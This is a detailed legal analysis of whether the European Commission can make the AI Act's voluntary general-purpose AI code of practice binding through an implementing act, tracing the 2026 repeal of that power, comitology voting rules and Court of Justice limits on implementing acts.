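# Can the European Commission give a voluntary AI code of practice legal force through an implementing act?

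## The duties on model providers and the code written to meet them

The European Commission can no longer give a voluntary AI code of practice legal force through an implementing act. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) included this power when it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the chapter containing the power applied only from 2 August 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed the power on 27 July 2026. The Commission can still write its own binding rules in some circumstances, mainly where a code is missing or proves inadequate.

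A code of practice is a voluntary document that sets out ways to meet duties in the AI Act. Its legal status matters because the Act describes the duties of the companies that provide the best-known AI models briefly and in broad terms, and most of the practical detail is in the code.

### Models and their providers

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and a model is the trained component inside it. Under the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many kinds of downstream system. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models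 of the French company Mistral as examples. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, added the chapter on such models to the Commission's 2021 proposal.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model (or has someone else develop it) and puts it on the market under their own name, whether for money or for free. A provider based outside the Union owes the same duties once it offers its model there, and must generally appoint a representative in the Union first.

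### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keep that documentation current, and give it to the authorities on request. It must separately give companies that want to build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rights-holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Finally, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

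Annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of the two sets of documentation, but not of the copyright policy. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current wording of an exception to both documentation duties for providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and architecture public. These providers still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exception does not apply if the model presents systemic risk.

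Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are risks specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", where the harm could affect the Union market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

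In practice, classification depends largely on how much computation was used to train the model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps (10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold.

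Providers of these models have four further duties, on top of those in Article 53:

1. to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
2. to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level;
3. to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
4. to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it sits on.

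### Why the duties need detail

Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how much mitigation is enough, how often to test, or when in development to begin. People can honestly disagree about what "adequate", "sufficiently detailed" and "state of the art" mean, and since August 2026 a provider that interprets them wrongly has risked a fine.

Copyright is the best example of the difficulty. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describe rights-holders who wanted strict technical measures on the use of their works in training, and model providers who wanted more freedom. Given the legal uncertainties, either approach could have gone into the code. Much of the argument was about robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. It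 was not designed for reserving copyright, and rights-holders complain that it gives them too few options, though they have not agreed on a replacement. Providers that sign the code commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and to complying with other appropriate machine-readable protocols. This commitment is a substantive choice between the interests of two industries, and it is not in Article 53.

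The Commission has also published guidelines on these duties, mostly about which models and companies the duties apply to. According to its *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

### The institutions and their instruments

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the legislation. The AI Board, a different body with one representative from each member state, advises on how to apply the Act.

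Detail can reach a provider through several legal instruments, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart.

- An **implementing act** is a binding Commission act that sets uniform conditions for carrying out an EU law, and the Commission adopts it under the control of the member states.
- A **delegated act** is also binding, but it supplements or amends non-essential parts of the law itself; the Commission can use one to change the 10^25 threshold, for instance, or to rewrite the annexes on documentation.
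- A **harmonised standard** is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, with a reference in the EU's Official Journal.
- A **code of practice** is the voluntary document already described, which the AI Office has a duty to "encourage and facilitate".

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Providers of these models have therefore had no such standard to use instead of the code.

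### How the GPAI Code came about

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models (GPAI Code) is meant to "detail out" the rules for providers, according to the AI Office's invitation to take part (European Commission, 2024). Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force, which was a short time to write a document with no real precedent.

Public work on the code began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting. Nearly 1,000 people attended, including model providers, companies that build on their models, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). An earlier consultation had drawn almost 430 submissions. The participants split into four working groups. After an open call, the AI Office had chosen independent experts from outside the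 Commission as chairs and vice-chairs of each group, and these experts drafted the code. The chairs of three of the groups, Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, are named with six vice-chairs on what became the chapter on safety and security.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. The third came about three weeks late, on 11 March 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text was due in May but appeared on 10 July 2025, some ten weeks late.

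Counts of the people involved vary. The European Commission's press release for the final text, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), credits 13 independent experts with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The AI Office's farewell message to participants, reprinted in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 pieces of feedback across three rounds of drafting. The lower figure probably excludes people who joined the process but didn't stay for all of it.

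The consultation did not produce agreement. Marcelin and Apraxine report that the first three drafts failed to satisfy stakeholders and that the fourth had a mixed reception. Some large technology companies complained of measures they thought went beyond the AI Act, while others welcomed the changes. Civil society groups, including rights-holders, acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied. The complaint about going beyond the Act would matter more if the code were binding, because a provider that objects to such measures can decline to sign a voluntary code.

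Outside experts wrote the code, and the companies it would affect took part in the process. Neither the Parliament nor the Council voted on it. According to the July press release, the Commission "received" the final version. That word is accurate, because the Commission had organised the drafting and followed it closely but had not enacted the text.

### What the GPAI Code contains

The final text has 40 measures in three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models and correspond to the duties in Article 53. The Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, in which a provider can record what the Act requires it to document. The Copyright chapter has five measures, including one on web crawlers. The Safety and Security chapter is by far the longest and concerns only Article 55, so it is relevant only to the few providers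 of the most advanced models. A provider need not sign all three chapters. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter only.

The first commitment in that chapter shows the chapter's level of detail. Article 55 sets out the corresponding duty, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, in about thirty words and gives no dates. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns that duty into a requirement to adopt a written Safety and Security Framework. The framework must define risk tiers and the criteria for judging a risk acceptable. It must also describe the safeguards the company would need at each tier, estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and specify who in the company is responsible for what.

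A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. A company that notifies the Commission on 1 March must therefore confirm its framework by 29 March, or earlier if it wants to release the model before 12 April. The signatory must give the AI Office access to an unredacted version within five business days of confirmation. It must reassess the framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident.

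An inspector can check most of that with a calendar, which nobody could do with the wording of Article 55 alone. But such precise deadlines and procedures, written for the models of 2025, may fit later ones badly, and the drafters knew this. The chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to set up regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. Their statement accompanies *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

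The drafters wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the 10^25 threshold for computing power might soon capture far more than the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. A text written for a dozen or so large laboratories is not obviously suitable as a rule for every provider whose model exceeds the threshold.

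### When the duties began to apply

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the GPAI Code appeared. Providers of models on the market before that date generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. The AI Office instead held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it received information from providers and pressed them to improve their handling of systemic risk. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of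 a company's global annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office still holds the dialogues and describes them as its first choice, keeping its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The Commission's power to approve a code had ended six days earlier. So the whole time it held that power, the Commission could not enforce the duties that an approved GPAI Code would have spelled out.

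## The power to approve a code, and its repeal in July 2026

Until 27 July 2026, two provisions of the AI Act allowed the Commission to approve a voluntary code by implementing act. The more important one was in Article 56(6), which concerns codes for general-purpose AI models. Its first subparagraph covered monitoring the codes and judging whether they were adequate. Its second allowed the Commission to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union" (2024 wording, reproduced in SpringLex, 2024). To do so, the Commission had to use the examination procedure, in which a committee of member states votes on the draft act.

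The second subparagraph did not define general validity or set any conditions or deadline for approval. The word "may" left the choice to the Commission, so nobody could require it to approve a code.

Article 50(7) gave the Commission a matching power to approve codes on marking and labelling AI-generated content by implementing act, following the procedure in Article 56(6). The Commission can still adopt common rules instead if it finds a labelling code inadequate.

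Recital 117, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, presents approval and common rules as alternatives. The Commission could approve a code for general-purpose models and give it general validity, or it could write common rules if the code was unfinished when the duties began to apply or if the AI Office found it inadequate.

The 2026 amending regulation, which is on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, replaced both paragraphs in full.

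| | Text of 2024 | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, "taking utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion |
| Approving a code for general-purpose models | The Commission may do so by implementing act and give the code general validity | No such power |
| Approving a labelling code | The Commission may do so by implementing act | No such power, but the Commission must assess whether the code is adequate |
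| Common rules where a labelling code is inadequate | The Commission may adopt them by implementing act | Unchanged |

Under the 2024 text, the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit, judged a code jointly. Now the Commission makes that judgement and must consider the Board's opinion. The Commission's own role is much the same as before, because the AI Office is part of it, but the member states have lost their share in the judgement as well as their vote on any approval.

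### Where the clause came from

The clause was introduced with the chapter on general-purpose models, which the Parliament and the Council added to the Commission's proposal. Negotiators settled the chapter's terms in December 2023.

Codes were still politically contested in the last weeks of those talks. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper in favour of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, then a common name for such models. The Parliament wanted duties in the law itself. The final Act includes both codes and legal duties. A power to approve the code fits that compromise well, because it would have let the Commission give official standing to details that the legislators had left out of the Act. But the published Act does not show who proposed the clause, and the negotiators held the decisive meetings in private.

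The drafters of the AI Act probably borrowed this wording from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law of 2016, because the two laws use very similar phrases. The 2016 law lets the Commission decide, by implementing act, that an approved code of conduct has "general validity within the Union". It does not define the phrase, which might explain why the AI Act's drafters did not define theirs.

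### An unused power

The Commission appears never to have used either power. The favourable assessment of the GPAI Code that it published in August 2025 was the adequacy judgement under the first subparagraph. That judgement needed no vote by the member states and gave the code no general validity.

The documents behind the repeal also suggest that the Commission had not approved any code. Its explanatory memorandum of November 2025 lists the GPAI Code with guidelines, templates and a help desk, as one of several initiatives that make the rules clearer, and does not mention any approval. The French government, which wanted to keep the power, wrote in February 2026 about approvals still to come. If the Commission had approved a code, the legislators would have needed to decide what happened to its general validity after the repeal. But in recital 41 of the amending regulation, where they give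 their reasons, they treat all the codes as documents of limited legal effect.

The Commission had little time to use the power. Article 56 applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission proposed to give up the power less than four months later, on 19 November 2025. By then its stated position was that uniform conditions of this kind should exist "only where strictly necessary" and that they were not strictly necessary here.

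The power to approve a labelling code was repealed before it began to apply. Article 50, which contained the power, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, and the repeal took effect six days earlier.

### The proposal of November 2025

The repeal began as a minor part of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was mainly about delaying and simplifying the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission did not include the repeal in the list of main measures at the start of the explanatory memorandum, but described it later in a single bullet point on the individual provisions. According to that bullet point, paragraphs 15 and 16 of Article 1 remove the Commission's powers to give codes general validity by implementing act.

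The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the package because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options that it could usefully compare. It proposed removing the two powers to approve codes and a third power, under which it was to adopt a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. Recital 23 of the proposal gave one general reason for removing all three. It also said that removing the third would give providers more flexibility, but it added nothing specific about codes.

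The proposal's operative text did not match the explanation. Paragraph 15 replaced the whole of Article 50(7), which removed the power to approve labelling codes. But paragraph 16 replaced only "the first subparagraph" of Article 56(6), and the power of approval in that article was in the second subparagraph, which the proposal did not change. If the legislators had adopted paragraph 16 as proposed, the Commission would, on the face of the text, have kept the power it said it was giving up.

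This was almost certainly a drafting mistake, since the memorandum and the recital are both clear about the aim. The new Article 50(7) did refer to the procedure in "Article 56(6), first subparagraph", which is odd wording for a paragraph that would soon have only one subparagraph. Perhaps the drafters made different assumptions about whether the second subparagraph would stay.

The mistake would have mattered because recital 23 could not have deleted the second subparagraph by itself. The Court of Justice has held, in *Nilsson* (1998) and other cases, that the preamble of an EU act has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. A court can use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but it would have found little unclear in an instruction to replace the first of two subparagraphs.

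### The correction in the Council

Cyprus held the Council presidency in the first half of 2026 and wrote the compromise texts. Its note on the first text, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 23 January. The Presidency wanted member states to be sufficiently involved in assessing labelling codes and proposed involving them through the AI Board. The note does not discuss paragraph 16.

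National governments responded to that first text with 226 pages of comments and amendments, dated 11 February, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. The article also reports that governments increasingly wanted to regain control over the most sensitive points.

The second text, which the Council's working group discussed on 18 February, corrected the mistake by replacing "paragraph 6" as a whole instead of only its first subparagraph. This change repealed the power. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), the Presidency's note on the second text, goes through the amendments one by one but does not mention this one. The Presidency may have regarded it as a clerical correction, which in a sense it was. The draft of Article 50(7) still referred to the "first subparagraph" of Article 56(6), although that paragraph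 would no longer have any others. The final regulation refers only to Article 56(6).

### France's objection

By early March, 21 governments had sent written comments on the second text. Only France opposed removing the provisions about approving codes. Its comments are in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working document of 5 March that sets each government's remarks beside the draft.

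France expressed a "strong reservation" and asked the Council to delete recital 23 and paragraph 16. It also proposed wording to restore the power to approve labelling codes in Article 50(7). France argued that only an implementing act guarantees member states an effective say over measures with such wide consequences, and that the AI Board does not offer the same legal certainty or oversight. It said that an assessment of adequacy alone would bypass scrutiny by national experts. France expected the labelling codes to be central to the technical response to information manipulation, which it called a top priority for European governments.

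France also argued that the proposal would work against the aim of simplification, because involving the member states early makes it less likely that authorities will interpret the rules differently or have to revise them later.

France's concern with codes was who decides, not a wish for heavier regulation in general. In the same comments, it proposed raising the computing threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, which would have released some models from the strictest duties.

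The objection is partly right. A committee vote gives governments more control than an opinion does, even an opinion of which the Commission must take "utmost account". But the old power gave them less control than France suggested. The Commission alone decided whether to propose approving a code. Member states could have blocked an approval, but they had no vote on the text of a code that the Commission left unapproved. The GPAI Code came into use without such an approval while the power still existed.

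France's point about costs also applies to some codes more than others. France wrote that member states bear most of the operational and budgetary consequences of the decisions in question. That is a fair description of rules on AI systems, many of which national authorities supervise, so the point has some force for labelling codes. It has very little force for the GPAI Code, because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models under Article 88 of the Act.

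### New reasons and final adoption

The Presidency kept the removal of the power and added reasons for it. In the second text, issued by the Council of the European Union (2026) in February, recital 23 still had the Commission's general wording about strict necessity. In the third, prepared by the Council of the European Union (2026) for a meeting on 9 March, the recital had two new sentences. The first states that codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity, so approval by implementing act is not strictly necessary. The second states that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate.

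The Presidency described the new sentences as "further justification" for the removal in its covering note of 6 March, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). They look like a reply to France, although the note does not name it, because France was the only government that objected to the removal in the round of comments due by 26 February. The new sentences do not address France's complaint about the loss of member state control.

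The Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, after the correction to paragraph 16 and the new reasons had already appeared in Council texts. Negotiators from the institutions met on 6 May, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed the resulting agreement on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). On 16 June, the European Parliament (2026) adopted a first-reading position that replaced its March amendments and is identical to the final law.

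The rule on assessing labelling codes changed in the last months of negotiation. In the Commission's proposal and the second Council text, the assessment was optional and covered only Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. The final text requires the Commission to assess whether a code is adequate and to publish its judgement. The assessment must now cover Article 50(4) as well, which requires those who use AI systems to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text. The legislators also removed the Commission's power to approve a labelling code.

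The regulation is dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). EU regulations usually enter into force twenty days after publication, but the legislators chose three days because most of the AI Act was due to start applying on 2 August.

### Whether the stated reason holds

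The reasoning from the third Council text is now in recital 41 of the amending regulation. The Commission should adopt uniform conditions by implementing act only where strictly necessary, and codes of practice have "limited legal effect". In particular, they do not grant a presumption of conformity, the legal rule by which a company that follows a given standard counts as complying unless someone shows otherwise. On this reasoning, codes do not need approval by implementing act.

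But the second step describes codes that nobody has approved. The old power was meant to give a code a further status, so the modest effect of a code without that status cannot show that the status was useless.

A better version of the argument is based on Article 53(4) of the AI Act, which attaches the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards and only allows providers to "rely on" codes. An approved code would have been subject to the same article, so approval might have added very little, and the member states might have been voting on an act with hardly any consequences. But this depends on what general validity meant, and recital 41 does not mention it.

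Even if approval was unnecessary, the Commission could have kept the power and continued not to use it. The reason for removing it was probably that even an unused power created uncertainty. A company that declined to sign the GPAI Code could not rule out that the Commission would later approve the code and give it some effect on companies that had not signed. Removing the power ended that uncertainty, which fits the regulation's general aim of making the Act easier to apply. The legislators did not give this reason, but it is stronger than the one in the recital.

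Recital 41 is also loosely drafted. Taken literally, it refers to removing the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts under Article 50(7), but the new Article 50(7) keeps one, for common rules where a code is inadequate. The two can be reconciled because common rules fill a gap when no adequate code exists, so they can be "strictly necessary" in a way that approving an adequate code is not. The recital also wrongly cites Article 54(2) as one of the provisions that let providers rely on codes. Article 54 covers the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the Union, and the correct provision, for models with systemic risk, is Article 55(2). The error was already in the March 2026 text and remains in the published law, but it has no legal consequence because Article 55(2) applies despite the wrong citation.

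Recital 41 does justify the narrower conclusion that no company lost a legal benefit on 27 July 2026, because providers could already rely on an adequate code without approval and still can. The repeal removed the Commission's option to approve a code, along with the member states' vote on approval, which they had never had occasion to cast.

### The old text in circulation

The amending regulation changed the articles of the AI Act but not recital 117, which still says that the Commission may approve a code and give it general validity. The recital has no effect, because the EU treaties require a binding legal provision before the Commission can adopt an implementing act, and the only provisions that gave it this power have been repealed. A recital cannot preserve the power, for the same reason that recital 23 in the Commission's faulty draft could not have repealed it.

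Readers can easily come across the old version of the Act online. The Official Journal text of 12 July 2024 is authentic and permanently available, and it will always contain the second subparagraph of Article 56(6) because it records what the legislators originally adopted. Many unofficial sites copied that text. Guides and legal commentary from 2024 and 2025, including official ones, describe the power in the present tense, which was correct then.

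The quickest way to check whether a text reflects the repeal is to read Article 56(6). The old version opens with the AI Office and the Board and has a second part beginning "The Commission may". The version now in force opens with the Commission and the Board and ends with the Commission's duty to publish its assessment of the codes. A consolidated text (one that incorporates later amendments) is reliable on this point only if it is dated 27 July 2026 or later. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, dated 30 July 2026, is late enough and shows the amendments against the earlier text.

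## How an implementing act is adopted, limited and challenged

The repeal of July 2026 removed the Commission's power to approve codes through implementing acts, but the Commission can still use these acts for other purposes, such as setting common rules for labelling under the new Article 50(7), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The limits on implementing acts determine how much force an approval could have given a code, and they still apply to any binding rules the Commission writes instead.

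### Implementing acts and delegated acts

By default, member states carry out EU law. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated version, European Union, 2020), a law that needs uniform conditions for its implementation across the Union gives implementing powers to the Commission or, in special cases, to the Council. Because the Commission then does work that would otherwise fall to member states, the Treaty provides for them to supervise it.

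When the Commission adopts a delegated act, it does some of the legislature's work under the legislature's supervision. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) allows a law to delegate the power to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of that law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. It may let the Parliament or the Council revoke the power, or block a particular act by objecting to it.

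The AI Act uses both delegated and implementing acts. Article 97, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XI*, lists the Act's delegated powers and does not include Article 56. The legislators treated approving a code under Article 56 as implementation, which gave national governments a vote on it but also restricted what an approved code could contain.

The Court of Justice of the European Union gives legislators a good deal of freedom in choosing between delegated and implementing acts. In *Commission v Parliament and Council* (2014), the Commission challenged a provision requiring it to set the European Chemicals Agency's fees for biocides (products such as disinfectants and pesticides) by implementing act. It argued that the task involved filling gaps in the law and so called for a delegated act. The Court, which reviews the legislators' choice only for manifest error, dismissed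 the case. The legislators had already settled the main principle, that fees should cover the agency's costs and no more, and had set conditions on refunds, waivers and small companies, so the Commission had only detail to add.

The approval clause in the AI Act came with much less guidance than those fee rules, which made it harder to defend. A defender would have had to rely on the framework in Articles 53 and 55 and in Article 56(2), which lists topics for a code to cover. In the 2024 text on ai-act-law.eu, these topics include the level of detail in training summaries and the procedures for managing systemic risks. That framework is probably enough for the clause to survive a test of manifest error.

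### From draft to vote

Article 98(2) of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 98 Committee procedure* (2024), applies the examination procedure in Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011).

The Commission writes the draft and submits it to a committee of member state representatives. A Commission official chairs the committee but cannot vote. The committee normally meets no sooner than 14 days after receiving the draft. Until the committee delivers its opinion, any member may suggest amendments and the chair may present a new version. The chair can also ask for the opinion in writing. Members who don't reply are then counted as agreeing, but any member can insist on a meeting.

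The committee follows the Council's voting rules. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a qualified majority needs at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

| Opinion | What produces it | After the committee's vote | After a vote in the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|---|
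| Positive | A qualified majority in favour | The Commission must adopt the act | The Commission must adopt the act |
| None | No qualified majority either way | The Commission may adopt the act, with three exceptions | The Commission may adopt the act |
| Negative | A qualified majority against | The Commission may not adopt the act | The Commission may not adopt the act |

The exceptions in the middle row apply when a simple majority of member states opposes the draft, when the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion, or when the act concerns certain sensitive subjects. The AI Act does not forbid adoption without an opinion. But the sensitive subjects include "the protection of the health or safety of humans", and the Act defines systemic risk partly by harm to public health and safety. An act on the GPAI Code's Safety and Security chapter would arguably fall under this exception,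 while an act on the Copyright chapter would not.

Where an exception applies, or where the opinion is negative, the Commission can submit an amended draft to the same committee within two months or take the draft to the appeal committee within one month. Member states also sit on the appeal committee and can send more senior representatives. If the appeal committee reaches no opinion either, the Commission may adopt the act, even on a sensitive subject. A recital commits the Commission to avoid, as far as possible, going against a "predominant position" in the appeal committee in sensitive sectors, but this is more a political undertaking than a legal bar.

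### A vote worked through

Suppose the Commission had proposed to approve the GPAI Code in the spring of 2026, and Germany, France and Italy, whose joint paper of 2023 had called for codes of conduct, had voted against. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the population shares for votes in 2026: 18.47% for Germany, 15.18% for France and 13.19% for Italy, or 46.84% together.

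The other 24 states, all in favour, would have represented 53.16% of the population, well short of the required 65%, but the approval would still have passed. Under the Council's rules, a blocking minority must include at least four states, so the population requirement does not apply if fewer than four vote against. The committee would have delivered a positive opinion, and the Commission would have had to adopt the act.

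If Malta, with 0.13% of the population, had abstained, four states would have withheld support, and the remaining 23, with 53.03%, would no longer have formed a qualified majority. The opponents would also have fallen far short of one, so the committee would have delivered no opinion. The Commission could then have chosen whether to adopt the act, unless the exception for health and safety applied.

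Small states can also stop a draft at this stage if enough of them oppose it. The 14 smallest have only 11.6% of the EU's population, but they are a simple majority of the 27 member states, so their opposition would have forced the Commission to amend the draft or go to the appeal committee. Opponents would have needed a qualified majority to defeat it there.

So a government that dislikes a draft has to persuade many others to vote against it, while the Commission can often proceed if governments are divided. France argued in February 2026 that only an implementing act gives member states an effective say. This is true of governments as a group but less true of any one of them, even one as large as France.

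### The Parliament's part

The Parliament has no vote in this procedure, but the Commission must give it the committee's agendas and the draft acts. Under Article 11 of the 2011 regulation, either the Parliament or the Council may tell the Commission at any time that a draft exceeds the powers in the underlying law. The Commission must then review the draft and say whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it, but it is free to keep it.

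Article 11 is also limited to questions of legality. It would give members of the Parliament no formal way to object that a code was too weak on child safety, for example, or too strict on small companies. By contrast, where the law provides for objections to a delegated act, a majority of the Parliament's members can block it for any reason.

The Parliament had more influence, though informally, on the GPAI Code itself, because the drafters met the Parliament's working group on the AI Act during each round of drafting. An approval would have come after the drafting, when the Parliament's only effective remedy was to sue.

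### What an implementing act may contain

The Parliament did sue in an earlier case, which produced the main test of what an implementing act may contain. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Parliament challenged a Commission decision reorganising EURES, a network through which national employment services exchange job vacancies. The Parliament argued that six of the decision's provisions added to the underlying regulation on the free movement of workers. One opened the network to private employment agencies, and another promoted the mobility of young workers.

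The Court held that an implementing act may provide "further detail" on a law if it complies with the law's essential general aims and is necessary or appropriate for carrying out the law without supplementing or amending it. An implementing act may not supplement even the law's non-essential elements, because the Treaty reserves that power for delegated acts.

It is hard to distinguish in the abstract between giving further detail and supplementing, and the Court took a broad view of what counts as further detail. The underlying regulation required member states to designate "specialist services" and did not mention private agencies. The Court reasoned that no provision reserved the work for public bodies, so admitting private ones only gave further detail. It also rejected the other five complaints.

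An implementing act can go quite far on this approach. *Online platforms and VAT collection* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) summarises a tax case about Fenix, which operates the platform OnlyFans. Fenix kept 20% of what fans paid to creators and charged VAT only on that share. The British tax authority wanted VAT on the full payment, relying on a Council implementing regulation that presumes an online platform supplies the services sold through it. A platform cannot rebut the presumption if it authorises the charge or the delivery, or sets the general terms.

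The Court held that the Council had only clarified the VAT directive. The directive already treated an intermediary acting in its own name as the supplier, and the implementing regulation specified when a platform was in that position. An implementing act can therefore determine how a general rule applies to a particular kind of company, even at considerable cost to the company, provided that this application follows from the law.

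Implementing powers do not extend to political choices that belong to the legislature. In 2012 the Court annulled Council rules on patrols at the Union's sea borders because they involved such choices, including what powers border guards should have over the people they intercepted.

### Three measures of the GPAI Code under this test

The Model Documentation Form is the easiest of the three, because it mainly arranges information that the Act already requires. A binding version would count as further detail as long as it kept close to the annexes on documentation. To add substantially to those annexes, the Commission would need a delegated act under Article 53(6). It could not use an implementing act to avoid the Parliament's right to object to delegated acts.

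The Safety and Security Framework is a harder case. Requiring providers to write down how they will handle systemic risks is a fairly natural way to spell out Article 55. But the code also requires signatories to give the AI Office access to the unredacted framework without waiting for a request, whereas under the Act providers hand over technical documentation when the authorities ask for it. Making the code's requirement binding would look more like creating a new duty. The Commission could reply that the framework concerns Article 55, which does not address this, and that the Court accepted an argument from silence in the EURES case. That reply seems weaker here because the legislators did decide how the authorities should get documents, which is by requesting them.

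Industry critics of the code objected especially to external evaluation. Signatories commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to evaluating the models themselves. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is as safe as one already assessed or if they have searched for qualified evaluators without success. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not mention outsiders. Recital 114 mentions both internal and independent external testing, "as appropriate".

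Critics can read that phrase as leaving the choice to providers. On that reading, a binding requirement would amend the law by removing that choice. The Commission could answer that it was only specifying when external testing is appropriate, and the code's exceptions for cases where such testing makes little sense would support that answer. The EURES judgment favours the Commission, but the burden on companies here would be heavier than any in that case, so a court could decide either way.

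These limits do not affect the code as a voluntary document. A signatory can agree to do more than the law requires, because the ban on supplementing the law applies to the Commission's acts, not to a company's promises. But to make the same text binding, the Commission would have had to check each measure against the Act and drop any that supplemented it. The old clause referred to approving "a code of practice", so it is doubtful whether the Commission could have approved only part of one.

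### Outside drafters and the *Meroni* limit

The GPAI Code's authorship raises another problem, because EU institutions may not hand their discretion to outsiders. The leading case is *Meroni* (1958). The European Coal and Steel Community charged steel producers a levy to fund a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. Its executive, the High Authority, had left two private-law bodies to run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment and won.

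The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly supervise their use, but not a wide discretion, because the delegate would then make policy choices in the institution's place. The Court also objected that the two bodies did not have to give reasons for their decisions, whereas the High Authority would have had to.

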